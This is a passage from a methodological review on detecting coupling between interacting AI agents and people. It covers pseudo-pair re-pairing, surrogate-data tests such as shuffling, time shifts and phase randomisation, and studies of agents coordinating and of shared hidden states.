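The agents in the tangram game were certainly coupled. The guesser could not see the highlight, so only the informant's message could show which piece was the target. A random guess would be right 5% of the time. Successful rounds took an average of 2.03 turns, and the minimum is two (one for the description and one for the answer), so the guesser in these rounds was nearly always right after a single description.

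Re-pairing did not reveal this influence because both halves of each pseudo-pair were about the same piece. Matching by piece treats the target as a shared input, although the guesser learned it only from the informant. This is reasonable for a study of pacts, since people who have never met will also use similar words for the same piece, but it would be a mistake in a study of whether one agent affects the other at all.

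The result supports only the claim that, on this measure, the wording of GPT-5 agents did not detectably depend on which partner they had played with. The agents also had little opportunity to form pacts, because a piece came up only 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 times for people. The instructions did not reward brevity, and the study tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer ones.

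Researchers could make a null result easier to interpret by planting an effect. In some extra sessions, they could instruct one agent to adopt its partner's name for each piece. If these sessions scored no higher than pseudo-pairs, the measure could not have detected pacts in the main experiment either.

### Do models form conventions with a partner?

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Pairs of GPT-5 agents described ten tangrams to each other, each tangram five times, and swapped roles after every turn. Their accuracy rose from 56% in the first block of ten to 99% in the fourth. The agents' successive descriptions of a figure had more words in common than those of human pairs, but the average length of the agents' descriptions barely changed, from 58 words to 56.

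Jones and colleagues argue that the agents must have built real conventions, because agents that merely thought alike would have done well from the start. This is a fair reason to doubt that similarity explains everything. But both agents saw the target and the matcher's choice after every round, so each may have learned how GPT-5 tends to describe each figure, which would help with any GPT-5 partner. The study did not test this by re-pairing its agents. If an agent's last description of a figure resembled those from other pairs as much as its own partner's, the wording would reflect how the model generally describes that figure rather than a convention specific to the pair.

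In a second experiment, the prompt asked for short, human-like descriptions that became shorter over time. GPT-5 pairs wrote about as briefly as people and still had high accuracy and overlap. The shortening is not evidence of a convention, since the prompt requested it. But labels as short as "leaping dancer" would suit pseudo-pairs much better than 58-word descriptions, because two pairs could easily choose different labels.

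In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), accuracy moved the other way, falling from 92% to 77% as 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 agents matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. Descriptions did not get shorter, and at least 60% of the words in each came from the previous round's description of the same basket. The same agent described the baskets in every round, so this overlap mainly shows the agent's consistency with itself. The two studies differed in their pictures, roles and reasoning settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the opposite trends.

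*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that further training on data from human conversations significantly improved models' ability to form conventions, even though the training did not include the test game.

The clearest evidence that models adapt to a partner comes from Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. They gave 17 GPT-4o agents different writing styles and had each one talk to every other about what makes a good day. They removed 12 conversations that had got stuck in repetition, which left 124. For each grammatical pattern that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the partner had used it in the first half, and whether a speaker in a different conversation had.

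A match was more likely within the same conversation, with an odds ratio of about 1.22. The same analysis of human telephone calls gave 1.26. Both figures adjust for how common each pattern was and how many patterns the earlier speaker had used. The agents had different styles, so they had room to converge. They may have adapted to each other's grammar directly, or a conversation may have drifted to a subject that calls for certain constructions. Either way, the effect probably came through the messages, because all the conversations began with the same question.

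Some studies change partners during the game instead of re-pairing the records afterwards. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5% of the time when partners were shuffled. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated at high rates in both conditions, and Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners. This suggests the models did not use a lasting relationship as people do. But a model that nearly always cooperates has little room to show an effect, and the conclusions rest on few runs.

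### Re-pairing agents across reruns

People can't have the same first conversation twice, but agents can. A researcher can restart two agents from the same state as often as needed, so pseudo-pairs of agents can be much better matched than those of people:

1. Run one scenario many times with the same model version, prompts, tools, starting files and schedule.
2. Give each agent its own new random seed in every run.
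3. Re-pair the records across runs by role, as in studies of people. Align them by turn number and cut them to the same length.
4. Apply the permutation test, with each run as one observation.

Nearly all the inputs that make agents alike, from weights to prompts, are then the same in real pairs and pseudo-pairs. The exceptions are inputs that both agents in a run share but that change between runs, such as a seed, a timestamp or a search result. These are like a slammed door that both people in a session hear, but a researcher can log them or hold them constant.

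Researchers should match runs on conditions fixed beforehand, not on outcomes the agents produced. If a study of price negotiations builds pseudo-pairs only from runs that ended at the same price, any influence on the price will appear in the pseudo-pairs too, and the surplus of real pairs over pseudo-pairs will shrink or vanish. Wang and colleagues' matching on success and number of turns carries some of this risk.

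The runs also have to differ from one another. At a temperature of zero, the seller may open at $900 and the buyer may reply with $700 in every run. Swapping partners between identical runs changes nothing, so the surplus is zero even if the buyer's reply depends entirely on the seller's offer.

### Swapping across scenarios or models

Agents from different scenarios make poor pseudo-pairs. Suppose half the runs are negotiations over a car and half are over an office lease. Two agents have a word overlap of 0.50 if they discuss the same thing and 0.10 if they don't, whether or not they exchange messages. Real pairs therefore average 0.50. If a researcher re-pairs agents at random across all the runs, about half of the pseudo-pairs will mix the scenarios, and the average across all pseudo-pairs will be about 0.30. The difference of 0.20 looks like coupling but comes entirely from the topic.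 Re-pairing within each scenario removes the difference, because those pseudo-pairs also average 0.50.

Eberstadt acknowledges this weakness in the comparison, because the unrelated turns came from other conversations, usually on other subjects. The odds of reusing a grammatical pattern from the real preceding turn were 2.0 to 4.3 times the odds of reusing one from an unrelated turn, compared with 1.22 times in Kandra and colleagues' single-topic conversations. A change of topic would raise this ratio, but the studies also used different models and time spans.

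Swapping partners between runs that use different models causes a similar error. If half the runs use two copies of GPT and half use two copies of Claude, random re-pairing will put some GPT agents with Claude agents. The real pairs may then score higher than the pseudo-pairs only because their members have the same weights. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 describe baskets to Claude Opus 4.5, first-round accuracy was 25%, against 92% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Each mixed combination ran at most twice, but a gap this large suggests that the models described or interpreted the baskets differently from the start.

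The error can also hide coupling. If every real pair consists of one GPT agent and one Claude agent, and careless re-pairing puts two GPT agents together, the pseudo-pairs may score higher than real pairs whose agents did influence each other.

### When every run ends the same way

Even a comparison with well-matched reruns can miss coupling if interaction always leads to the same result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 agents in a naming game. In each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters and gained points if their letters matched. The agents remembered only their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a group, yet every group settled on a single letter. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others.

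Two agents from the same run therefore always agree in the end, while two agents from different runs agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squares of the letters' chances of winning. If all ten letters are equally likely to win, that probability is 0.10, and the real pairs' surplus is 0.90. If one letter wins 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally, it is about 0.81, and the surplus is 0.19. If the same letter always wins, there is no surplus.

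The last case does occur. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups consistently settled on "A", which individual agents already preferred. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that the outcome becomes predictable above a critical group size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that this size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words available. It proposes rerunning a system to see whether it settles differently, as one test of whether a shared behaviour is a norm. A system that fails this test may still depend on interaction, and the paper has a separate category for such behaviour.

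A preference for "A" could produce agreement without any interaction, but in other cases interaction clearly mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no detectable preference among the ten letters in their first game, yet their groups favoured some letters over others. Comparing only the final letters across runs would understate the effect of interaction. Agreement during the early rounds is more informative, because agents in different runs may still favour different letters.

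## Surrogate data: shuffled and time-shifted records

Pseudo-pairs require several sessions, but sometimes only one exists. For example, a company may have a single log of two agents that worked together for a week, and it can't rerun the week. Researchers can then build a null distribution from that log by shuffling one agent's record or shifting it in time. These altered copies, called surrogate data, keep some properties of the original record but destroy its relation to the other agent's record. The results depend heavily on which properties the copies keep. The most important is autocorrelation, the dependence of a signal on its own past.

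### Why slow signals correlate by chance

Suppose two agents work on unrelated tasks for 200 turns, and a researcher records the length of each agent's messages. An agent's context contains its earlier messages, so after one long message, the next is likely to be long too. If messages one turn apart have a correlation of 0.9 and this fades geometrically, messages ten turns apart still have a correlation of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Each record therefore has only a few large swings in 200 turns, and two such records will often rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions, by chance.

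The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would produce the same spread of chance correlations. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to Bartlett in 1935 and gives a formula from Quenouille in 1947:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + 2 Σ *ρ*ₓ(*k*) *ρ*ᵧ(*k*)),

where *ρ*ₓ(*k*) and *ρ*ᵧ(*k*) are the two signals' autocorrelations at a distance of *k* turns, and the sum runs over all distances from 1 upwards. If the autocorrelations fade geometrically from *a* and *b*, this simplifies to

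*n*(effective) = *n* × (1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*).

With 200 turns and *a* = *b* = 0.9, the number of effective observations is 200 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about 21. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 1/√21, or 0.22, instead of 1/√200, or 0.07. If the turns are treated as independent, any correlation beyond about ±0.14 counts as significant at the 5% level, and about half of all unrelated pairs would exceed that. The agents would need about 1,900 turns for 200 effective observations.

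Autocorrelation can reduce the effective sample size of real data just as much. In *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 40 years of monthly climate measurements, or 480 values, were equivalent to about 50 independent values for one pattern of autocorrelation and about 25 for another. The correction matters only if both signals are autocorrelated. If either is not, every product in the formula is zero, and *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) confirms that the ordinary test is adequate.

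The formula applies to the ordinary correlation coefficient. Researchers use surrogates mainly because many other scores, such as the proportion of shared wording, have no equivalent formula. The researcher computes the score for the real pair, then alters one record many times and recomputes the score each time. The *p*-value then comes from the same formula as with re-pairing.

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* compares a single pair of autocorrelated records to a single patient, who is too small a sample to show whether diabetes and vision loss are related. Surrogates overcome this sample size of one only by assuming that the record is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. One stretch of the record can then serve as an example of what the agent might have done during another.

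### Full shuffling

The simplest surrogate puts one agent's 200 values in random order, which keeps the values but destroys their order and their alignment with the other agent's values. The null hypothesis is that the two records are unrelated and that the values in the record being shuffled come in no particular order. An autocorrelated record violates the second condition even when the two records are unrelated. In the example above, shuffled copies would have chance correlations of about 0.07, while unrelated real records have chance correlations of about 0.22, so the test would again give a false positive about half the time.

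A comparison between people and AI agents shows how easily such correlations arise. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), about 600 agents repeated an experiment that people had already completed. In each round, every player chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network or exploit them. The proportion of agents who cooperated in each round correlated with the proportion of people who did, at 0.44 to 0.62 depending on the network (*p* < 0.01 for all four correlations). The agents could not have influenced the people, but cooperation in both groups fell early and then levelled off, which is enough to produce a correlation.

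Those *p*-values came from the standard test of zero correlation. For their other measures, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used surrogates that drew each round's value independently, which removes autocorrelation just as full shuffling does. A correlation between trends is relevant to their question, which was whether the models reproduced the human trend, but using the same tests as evidence of coupling would be a mistake.

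They also correlated the changes from one round to the next. These correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, and only one of the four had a *p*-value below 0.05. Taking differences is often a good first remedy. If a signal's autocorrelation fades geometrically from 0.9, its successive changes have a correlation of only −0.05, so they are almost independent. But differences emphasise fast fluctuations, and influence that builds up over many turns may disappear along with the trend.

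### Block shuffling

Block shuffling cuts one record into segments and puts them in random order. Cassioli, Bellaert and colleagues recommend this method for brain recordings in *Investigating EEG Inter-brain Synchrony* because it preserves the order within each segment. The null hypothesis is that the records are unrelated and that the record being shuffled has no temporal dependence longer than one segment.

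How well this works depends on the length of the blocks. For the two agents above, a rough calculation gives a false-positive rate of 22% with blocks of 5 turns and 9% with blocks of 20 turns, when it should be 5%. Blocks of 40 turns would reduce it to about 7%, but 200 turns contain only five such blocks, which can be arranged in 120 ways. The joins between shuffled blocks also create jumps that the original record does not have. Yuan and Shou (2024) note in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that these jumps make the test inexact.

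### Time shifts

A circular time shift moves one record forwards and puts the part that runs past the end at the beginning. If the original is 1, 2, 3, 4, the surrogates are 4, 1, 2, 3, then 3, 4, 1, 2, then 2, 3, 4, 1. This keeps almost all of the record's order but destroys its alignment with the other record. The null hypothesis is that the two records are unrelated and that the shifted one is stationary.

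A circular shift is weakest where the old end of the record joins the old beginning. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* uses circular shifts on reading sessions of 30 to 100 minutes and warns that a slow drift over the session creates a jump at this join. Suppose two agents' messages both get steadily longer because their tasks get harder. The correlation is 1, but shifting one record by a fraction *s* of its length lowers it to 1 − 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is −0.5 at half the length. Every shift gives a lower value than the real alignment, so the test will always find a relation, even though each record contains only a trend.

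Shifted copies also resemble each other. A shift of 50 turns and one of 51 give nearly the same score, so they don't count as two independent comparisons. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, solved both problems with a test that Yuan and Shou later discovered independently. With 200 turns, it could work as follows:

1. Remove 19 turns from each end of A's record, which leaves 162.
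2. Compare these with 162 consecutive turns of B's record at 39 positions, from 19 turns too early to 19 turns too late. Nothing wraps round.
3. Call the relation significant at the 5% level only if the real alignment scores higher than all 38 others.

When scores change smoothly, the real alignment can come first by chance more often than once in 39 times. If the records are unrelated and B's is stationary, the chance of a false positive is still at most 1 in 20, whichever score the researcher uses. This is because among any 20 neighbouring positions, at most one can score higher than everything within 19 positions of it, and the real alignment is no more likely than any other position to be such a peak.

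The shift test also works with categories, such as which tool an agent is using. Harris simulated pairs of unrelated records, each 300 steps long, that stayed in one of two states until they switched at random to the other. A standard test for categories usually found a false relation, while the shift test did so in only 10 of 1,000 simulations. Yuan and Shou compared the shift test with several others, including block shuffling, circular shifts and a form of phase randomisation. Each of the others had a false-positive rate above 5% on at least one stationary system.

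The shift test is reliable, but in many of Yuan and Shou's simulations it detected real relations less often than other tests did. It also loses power when one record follows the other with a delay, because the best alignment is then not the unshifted one. Picking the best delay from the data would again favour chance matches, so the researcher has to test several delays and apply a stricter threshold to each. With five delays, each needs a threshold of 1%, which means removing 99 turns from each end and would leave only two turns of a 200-turn log. Delays are easier to handle with AI agents, because the log shows when each message arrived and the researcher can often fix the delay in advance.

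Turn-taking causes a different problem. Suppose the software lets only one agent act at a time, for periods of irregular length. One agent is always busy while the other waits, so their activity has a correlation of −1. Shifting one agent's record makes both appear busy at once some of the time, which weakens the correlation. The test correctly detects a relation, but the schedule would produce it even if neither agent read the other's messages. If the agents alternate strictly in turns of equal length, every shift by an even number of turns restores the original pattern, and the test can't detect anything. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing only A's messages with B's replies and shifting the replies by whole exchanges.

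### Phase randomisation

Any record can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Phase randomisation shifts each wave by a random fraction of its cycle and adds the waves up again. *Revealing brain network dynamics during the emotional state of suspense using TDA* writes each component as *A* exp(*iφ*), where *A* is its amplitude and *φ* its phase, and replaces it with *A* exp(*i*(*φ* + *ψ*)), where *ψ* is random. This preserves the autocorrelation, which the amplitudes determine, but destroys the alignment with other records as long as each record gets its own random phases. The suspense study was testing whether the correlations between regions of one brain changed over time, so it gave all the regions the same random phases to preserve those correlations. Because they preserve the correlations, surrogates of this kind could not reveal coupling.

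The null hypothesis is narrower than it looks because it requires the altered record to be stationary and Gaussian, which means roughly that its values follow a bell curve and depend on earlier values only through weighted sums. Yuan and Shou note that a common refinement also allows values that result from transforming such a record. Agent logs often look different. An agent may edit files in short bursts, or a record may contain only ones and zeros for whether it called a tool. Phase randomisation turns both into smooth fluctuations. If the score is sensitive to bursts, the real pair may differ from the surrogates only because the surrogates have no bursts. Trends cause the same problem as with circular shifts, because phase randomisation also treats the end of a record as continuing into its beginning.

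| Method | Keeps | Destroys | Null hypothesis | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffling | The values | All order, and alignment with the other agent | Unrelated records, with values in random order | Both signals are autocorrelated |
| Block shuffling | The values, and order within blocks | Order over longer periods, and alignment | Unrelated records, with no memory longer than a block | Blocks are too short, or there are too few |
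| Circular time shift | The values, and all order except at the join | Alignment | Unrelated records, with the shifted one stationary | There is a trend, a short record or a fixed cycle of turns |
| Phase randomisation | Average, variance and autocorrelation | Alignment, bursts and other irregular patterns | Unrelated records, with the altered one stationary and Gaussian | There is a trend, a burst or yes/no data |

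For a record with a known trend, Yuan and Shou suggest removing the trend, making surrogates from what remains and then adding the trend back. The surrogates then contain the same trend as the real record, so the trend can't produce a difference between them.

### A shared stimulus also beats the surrogates

All four methods destroy the alignment between the two agents' records, but also each altered record's alignment with everything else that happened at the time. If two people watch the same film and you shift one recording by a minute, their responses to the same gunshot no longer coincide. In the earlier model, where each signal is half film and half private noise, the real correlation is 0.5 and the surrogates average about zero, so the test gives a tiny *p*-value even though the viewers never met. The test rules out coincidence as the explanation for the correlation, but not a shared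 input.

Harris simulated two related records by making both switch to the same random state at the same random moments. Neither record influenced the other, but the test detected the relation in 869 of 1,000 simulations. Detecting it was correct for a test of independence. Yuan and Shou note that, in general, if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause.

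Studies of people sometimes draw a stronger conclusion. *Aligned bodies, united hearts* measured the posture and heart rate of pairs during an Islamic ritual prayer. To check whether the structure of the prayer could explain their synchrony, the study compared each pair with phase-randomised surrogates, and the real pairs scored higher on every measure. But the prayer prescribes when to bow and stand, and the surrogates no longer follow that sequence, so two people praying at the same time in separate rooms would also have scored higher than their surrogates. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* likewise describes phase randomisation as a way to tell genuine interaction from autocorrelation, but this leaves out anything that affected both people at once.

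Surrogate data can preserve the response to a shared stimulus if the stimulus repeats on a known schedule. Mazzini, Holler and Drijvers (2023), in *Studying naturalistic human communication using dual-EEG and audio-visual recordings*, suggest comparing one person's brain activity in one trial with their partner's in a different trial. In one of their conversation tasks, a tone every 60 seconds told people to change roles. If researchers align each trial to its tone and match the roles, the mismatched trials contain the same response to the tone. But what people said and heard still differs between trials, so this comparison controls for the schedule but not for every shared event.

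### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used surrogates to test whether agents coordinate when they can't exchange messages. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". Each agent saw its own earlier guesses, but not the other agents' guesses or the size of the group.

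The group usually can't succeed if all its members do the same thing. Suppose the target is 183. If all ten agents guess 18, the sum is 180, which is too low. If they all then guess 19, the sum is 190, which is too high. The group can go back and forth like this forever. It succeeds if, for example, seven agents guess 18 and three guess 19.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

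The main measures concern synergy, which is information that several sources provide only together. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and you want to know whether the coins match. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about this, but seeing both settles it. The whole bit of information is synergy. If both coins always landed the same way and you wanted to know how they had landed, either coin would be enough, and the information would be redundant. For two agents, Riedl divided the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

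total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergy.

A second score applies to the whole group. Let *V* be the group's error, meaning the sum of the guesses minus the target, and *X*ₖ the guess of agent *k* relative to an equal share of the target. Using mutual information *I*, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next).

The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions. Redundancy lowers the score. If each of ten agents provided the same bit of information about the next error, and the group's error also provided that bit, the score would be 1 − 10, or −9. Another measure is how much information three agents together provide about the group's next error.

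| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | *p*-value for the group score | *p*-value for three agents' joint information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.974 |
| Personas | 44% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.846 |
| Personas, and consider others | 18% | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last two columns test whether scores typically exceeded the median of their surrogates after a steady trend was removed from each agent's guesses. Only the agents told to consider others passed the test in the last column. They also differed most consistently from each other in how high they guessed or how their guesses changed. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair contributed almost nothing. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group, but the measures rank the prompts in nearly opposite orders, so the conclusion depends on which measure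 counts as coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better.

### What the row and column shuffles test

Each game can be written as a table with one row per round and one column per agent. The row shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round. This keeps the sum of the guesses, and therefore the group's error and the feedback, but destroys the link between an agent and its guesses. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't matter which agent made which guess. An agent that consistently guesses high would violate this even if it ignored the rest of the group.

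Riedl's main text describes the column shuffle as a time shift that preserves each agent's own behaviour and breaks the alignment between agents. The appendix describes a different procedure, which cuts the game into blocks of rounds (two rounds each in the robustness tests) and reorders them the same way for every agent. Guesses from the same round stay together, so the alignment between agents survives. This shuffle destroys the order of the rounds, and its null hypothesis is that the order does not matter beyond the length of a block.

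The order of rounds matters in this game even when the agents don't coordinate. An agent that receives "too high" will normally guess lower in the next round, and so will the other nine. A group can therefore differ from its surrogates simply because its members follow the feedback.

### Few significant runs, but a tiny pooled *p*-value

When Riedl compared the group score with block-shuffled surrogates, only about 21 of the 600 games (3.5%) had a *p*-value below 0.05. We would expect 30 by chance from a calibrated test. Yet when Riedl pooled all the *p*-values, the combined *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

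The pooling used Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln *p* over all the games. If the null hypothesis is true in all 600, the sum averages 1,200 with a standard deviation of about 49, and it has to reach about 1,650 for a pooled *p*-value of 10⁻¹⁶. The 21 significant games can't raise it that far on their own if each game's *p*-value was calculated by the usual rule. Under that rule, the smallest possible *p*-value with 200 shuffles is 1/201, which adds 10.6 to the sum. Even if all 21 games had this value and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the sum would be only about 1,200.

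One possible explanation is that many games had slightly low *p*-values. If the 579 other games were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.60, the sum would be about 1,650. This would fit a weak effect in most games that was too small to detect in any one. The games were short, with about 23% ending before the tenth round, so a single game provides little information. Surrogates with two-round blocks also keep about half of the original round-to-round steps, which makes them more like the real game.

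Another possibility is that some *p*-values were exactly zero. This happens if a researcher leaves the real game out of the count and no surrogate scores as high as it did. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such game would make the pooled *p*-value zero. If the software replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁶, about eight such games would be enough. Riedl does not report which formula the analysis used. A histogram of the 600 *p*-values would distinguish this explanation from the previous one, since it would show a few games at zero rather than a broad shift towards low values.

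The results for a smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, suggest a problem with calibration. About 3.3% of its games were significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled *p*-value was 1.000. A pooled value so close to 1 should be as rare as one very close to 0, so most of the individual *p*-values must have been unusually high. This is likely because Llama's groups mostly got stuck alternating between too high and too low, so each agent's guess carried much the same information about the next error. The score subtracts that information ten times, and shuffling the rounds destroys some of it, which would make the surrogates score higher than the real game.

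The pooled test's null hypothesis is that the order of rounds did not matter in any game. Even if the test is well calibrated, a tiny *p*-value would therefore show only that order mattered in at least some games, not that agents adapted to each other.

### Feedback as a shared input and a channel

The agents exchanged no messages, but they could still affect each other through the feedback. Suppose the target is 183 and nine agents' guesses add up to 170. If the tenth agent guesses 12, all ten receive "too low". If it guesses 14, they all receive "too high", and the other nine will probably guess lower in the next round. The feedback is also a shared input, so ten copies of one model will tend to react to it in the same way.

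Riedl partly addressed this by simulating agents that followed the midpoint rule exactly and ignored the others. Subtracting their behaviour from that of the real agents should remove the effect of following the feedback alone. The group score remained above its surrogates across all games after this correction. The results for synergy between pairs depended more on the correction used. In an analysis that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, removing a steady trend gave *p*-values of 0.0004 for the plain prompt, 0.0000032 for personas and 0.991 for agents told to consider others. Subtracting the simulated agents instead gave 0.999, 0.896 and 0.025, in the same order.

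Riedl interprets the second set as evidence that only the agents told to consider others coordinated beyond following the feedback. This is possible, but the *p*-value of 0.025 would not be significant after correcting for the three prompts tested, and the result reverses when a different adjustment method is used. The simulated agents also follow feedback in only one way. Real agents may round differently, remember only recent rounds or sometimes ignore the midpoint, and any of these differences could leave a pattern after the subtraction.

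To separate the two roles of feedback, researchers could add groups that receive feedback replayed from an earlier game. All ten agents in a group would still get the same words, but their guesses would no longer affect those words. If synergy were just as high in these groups, it would not depend on the agents' influence on each other.

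## Synchrony between the internal states of AI agents

Several groups have looked for synchrony between the hidden states of AI agents. *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), from Weizhe Hong's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the same analysis to both mice and AI agents.

### Activity patterns shared by two mice

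Each pair of mice spent 10 minutes on opposite sides of an opaque divider and then 20 minutes together, while miniature microscopes recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex. In some pairs the researchers recorded glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons, and in others GABAergic neurons, which inhibit them.

Earlier studies mostly averaged the activity of a whole region, whereas this one looked for combinations of neurons. Let *X* be a table of the first mouse's activity, with one row per moment and one column per neuron, and *Y* the same for the second mouse. If every neuron's activity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the product

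*C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*

shows how strongly each neuron in one brain varies with each neuron in the other. The method, partial least squares correlation, finds a set of weights for each brain that gives the two weighted sums the largest possible covariance. These weights define the first shared dimension. The second is the best one at right angles to the first, and so on.

The GABAergic recordings averaged 119 neurons per brain, which gives *C* 14,161 entries. With that many entries, the search will find some covariance even between unrelated recordings. The researchers therefore shifted one mouse's recording by a random lag and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted a dimension as shared only if its covariance and its correlation both exceeded 97.5% of the values from the shifted recordings.

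Mice that were together had several shared dimensions of neural activity, and separated mice had none. These dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in the activity of GABAergic neurons and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons. The average activity of the recorded neurons was also correlated between partners, but not significantly between mice from different pairs.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues also compared the recordings with phase-randomised copies, which had the same autocorrelation but only chance-level correlation between brains. They conclude that autocorrelation did not cause the correlation. But chance correlations can be positive or negative, so the copies' correlations would have averaged about zero in any case. More convincingly, the partners' brain signals were still correlated after the researchers removed the autocorrelation.

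The divider helps control for shared surroundings. A noise in the room would reach both mice with or without it, so the absence of shared dimensions during separation suggests that such noises were not their main cause. However, the separation lasted only half as long as the time together, which makes weak relations harder to detect. The divider also could not control for events that occur only when the mice are together, such as a fight that both feel.

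The researchers tracked 75 features of posture and movement to check whether the similarity came only from both mice moving or straining at the same time. Coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in behaviour. The shared activity also reflected partner behaviour that was unrelated to the mouse's own movements, and this accounted for 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. This fits the earlier model, in which each brain responds to its own animal's behaviour and, more weakly, to the partner's.

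### A chaser and an explorer

The artificial agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid. The explorer's goal was to visit new squares, and the chaser's was to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent could see a 7-by-7 area and had its own recurrent neural network of 256 units, which carried its hidden state from one step to the next. The networks shared no weights. The researchers trained ten pairs in this "social" version of the game and ten in a version where agents could not see each other and gained nothing special from a collision.

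After training, the social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social pairs. To test whether this was only because the social agents received similar inputs, the researchers let the non-social agents see their partners too. The non-social pairs still had almost no shared dimensions.

This control is weaker than it looks, because an input can make two agents alike only if their networks use it. Non-social agents were not rewarded for using their partner's position. If they received this information only after training, their networks had never learned to process it. In that case the input was also blank throughout training, so the training method's penalty on large weights would have pushed its weights towards zero.

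The social agents did use this input, and it was largely the same for both. When the two were close, each network received both agents' positions. Two networks that both represent these positions will have shared dimensions. Each agent's move also changes what the other sees, so some of the similarity reflects coupling. But two networks that only observed both positions, without interacting, would also have similar hidden states.

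### What happened when researchers removed the shared dimensions

With artificial agents, the researchers could delete the shared dimensions and see whether behaviour changed. If *h* is the chaser's hidden state and the columns of *P* are its ten strongest shared dimensions, the edited state is

*h*′ = (*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*h*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the only shared dimension is the first axis, the edited state is (0, 4). The chaser then chose its moves from the edited state in 100 new games.

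Chasers with edited states collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther from it on average. Removing 25 other directions with about the same total variance did not significantly reduce collisions, time in view or closeness to the explorer. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* calls these results direct evidence that synchronized patterns "causally drive social interactions".

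That claim is too strong, because deleting the strongest shared dimension also removed information that a chaser needs. The study had already found that this dimension represented the partner's behaviour better than the network as a whole did. Blindfolding a tennis player would likewise worsen the player's shots and make the player's brain activity less similar to the opponent's, but it would not show that the similarity had helped.

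The experiment shows that the chaser's behaviour depended on something in the shared dimensions, but not that it depended on their being shared. The researchers took the comparison directions from activity whose timing they had scrambled, so there was no reason for them to matter to the chaser's choices. A fairer comparison would remove directions that are equally useful for choosing moves but unrelated to the partner's hidden state.

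### Predicting one language model's hidden states from another's

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for synchrony between language models in conversation. They used SOTOPIA, an environment in which agents play characters with personalities, secrets and goals. In one scenario, two friends choose what to listen to, and one wants a favourite band while the other wants classical music. Each of the 90 scenarios had five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks. The researchers ran each task with three random seeds and stopped conversations after eight turns.

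Before each reply, they saved the model's hidden state at the last token of its prompt, in every layer. They then used ridge regression to predict one model's hidden states from the other's. If each row of *X* is a hidden state of model A and the matching row of *Y* is a hidden state of model B, the regression chooses the weights *W* and constants *b* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW* − *b*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖².

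The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which tend to fit noise in the data, and *λ*, here 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. For each pair of models, the regression was fitted on 80% of the 6,500 samples and tested on the other 20%. The test score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

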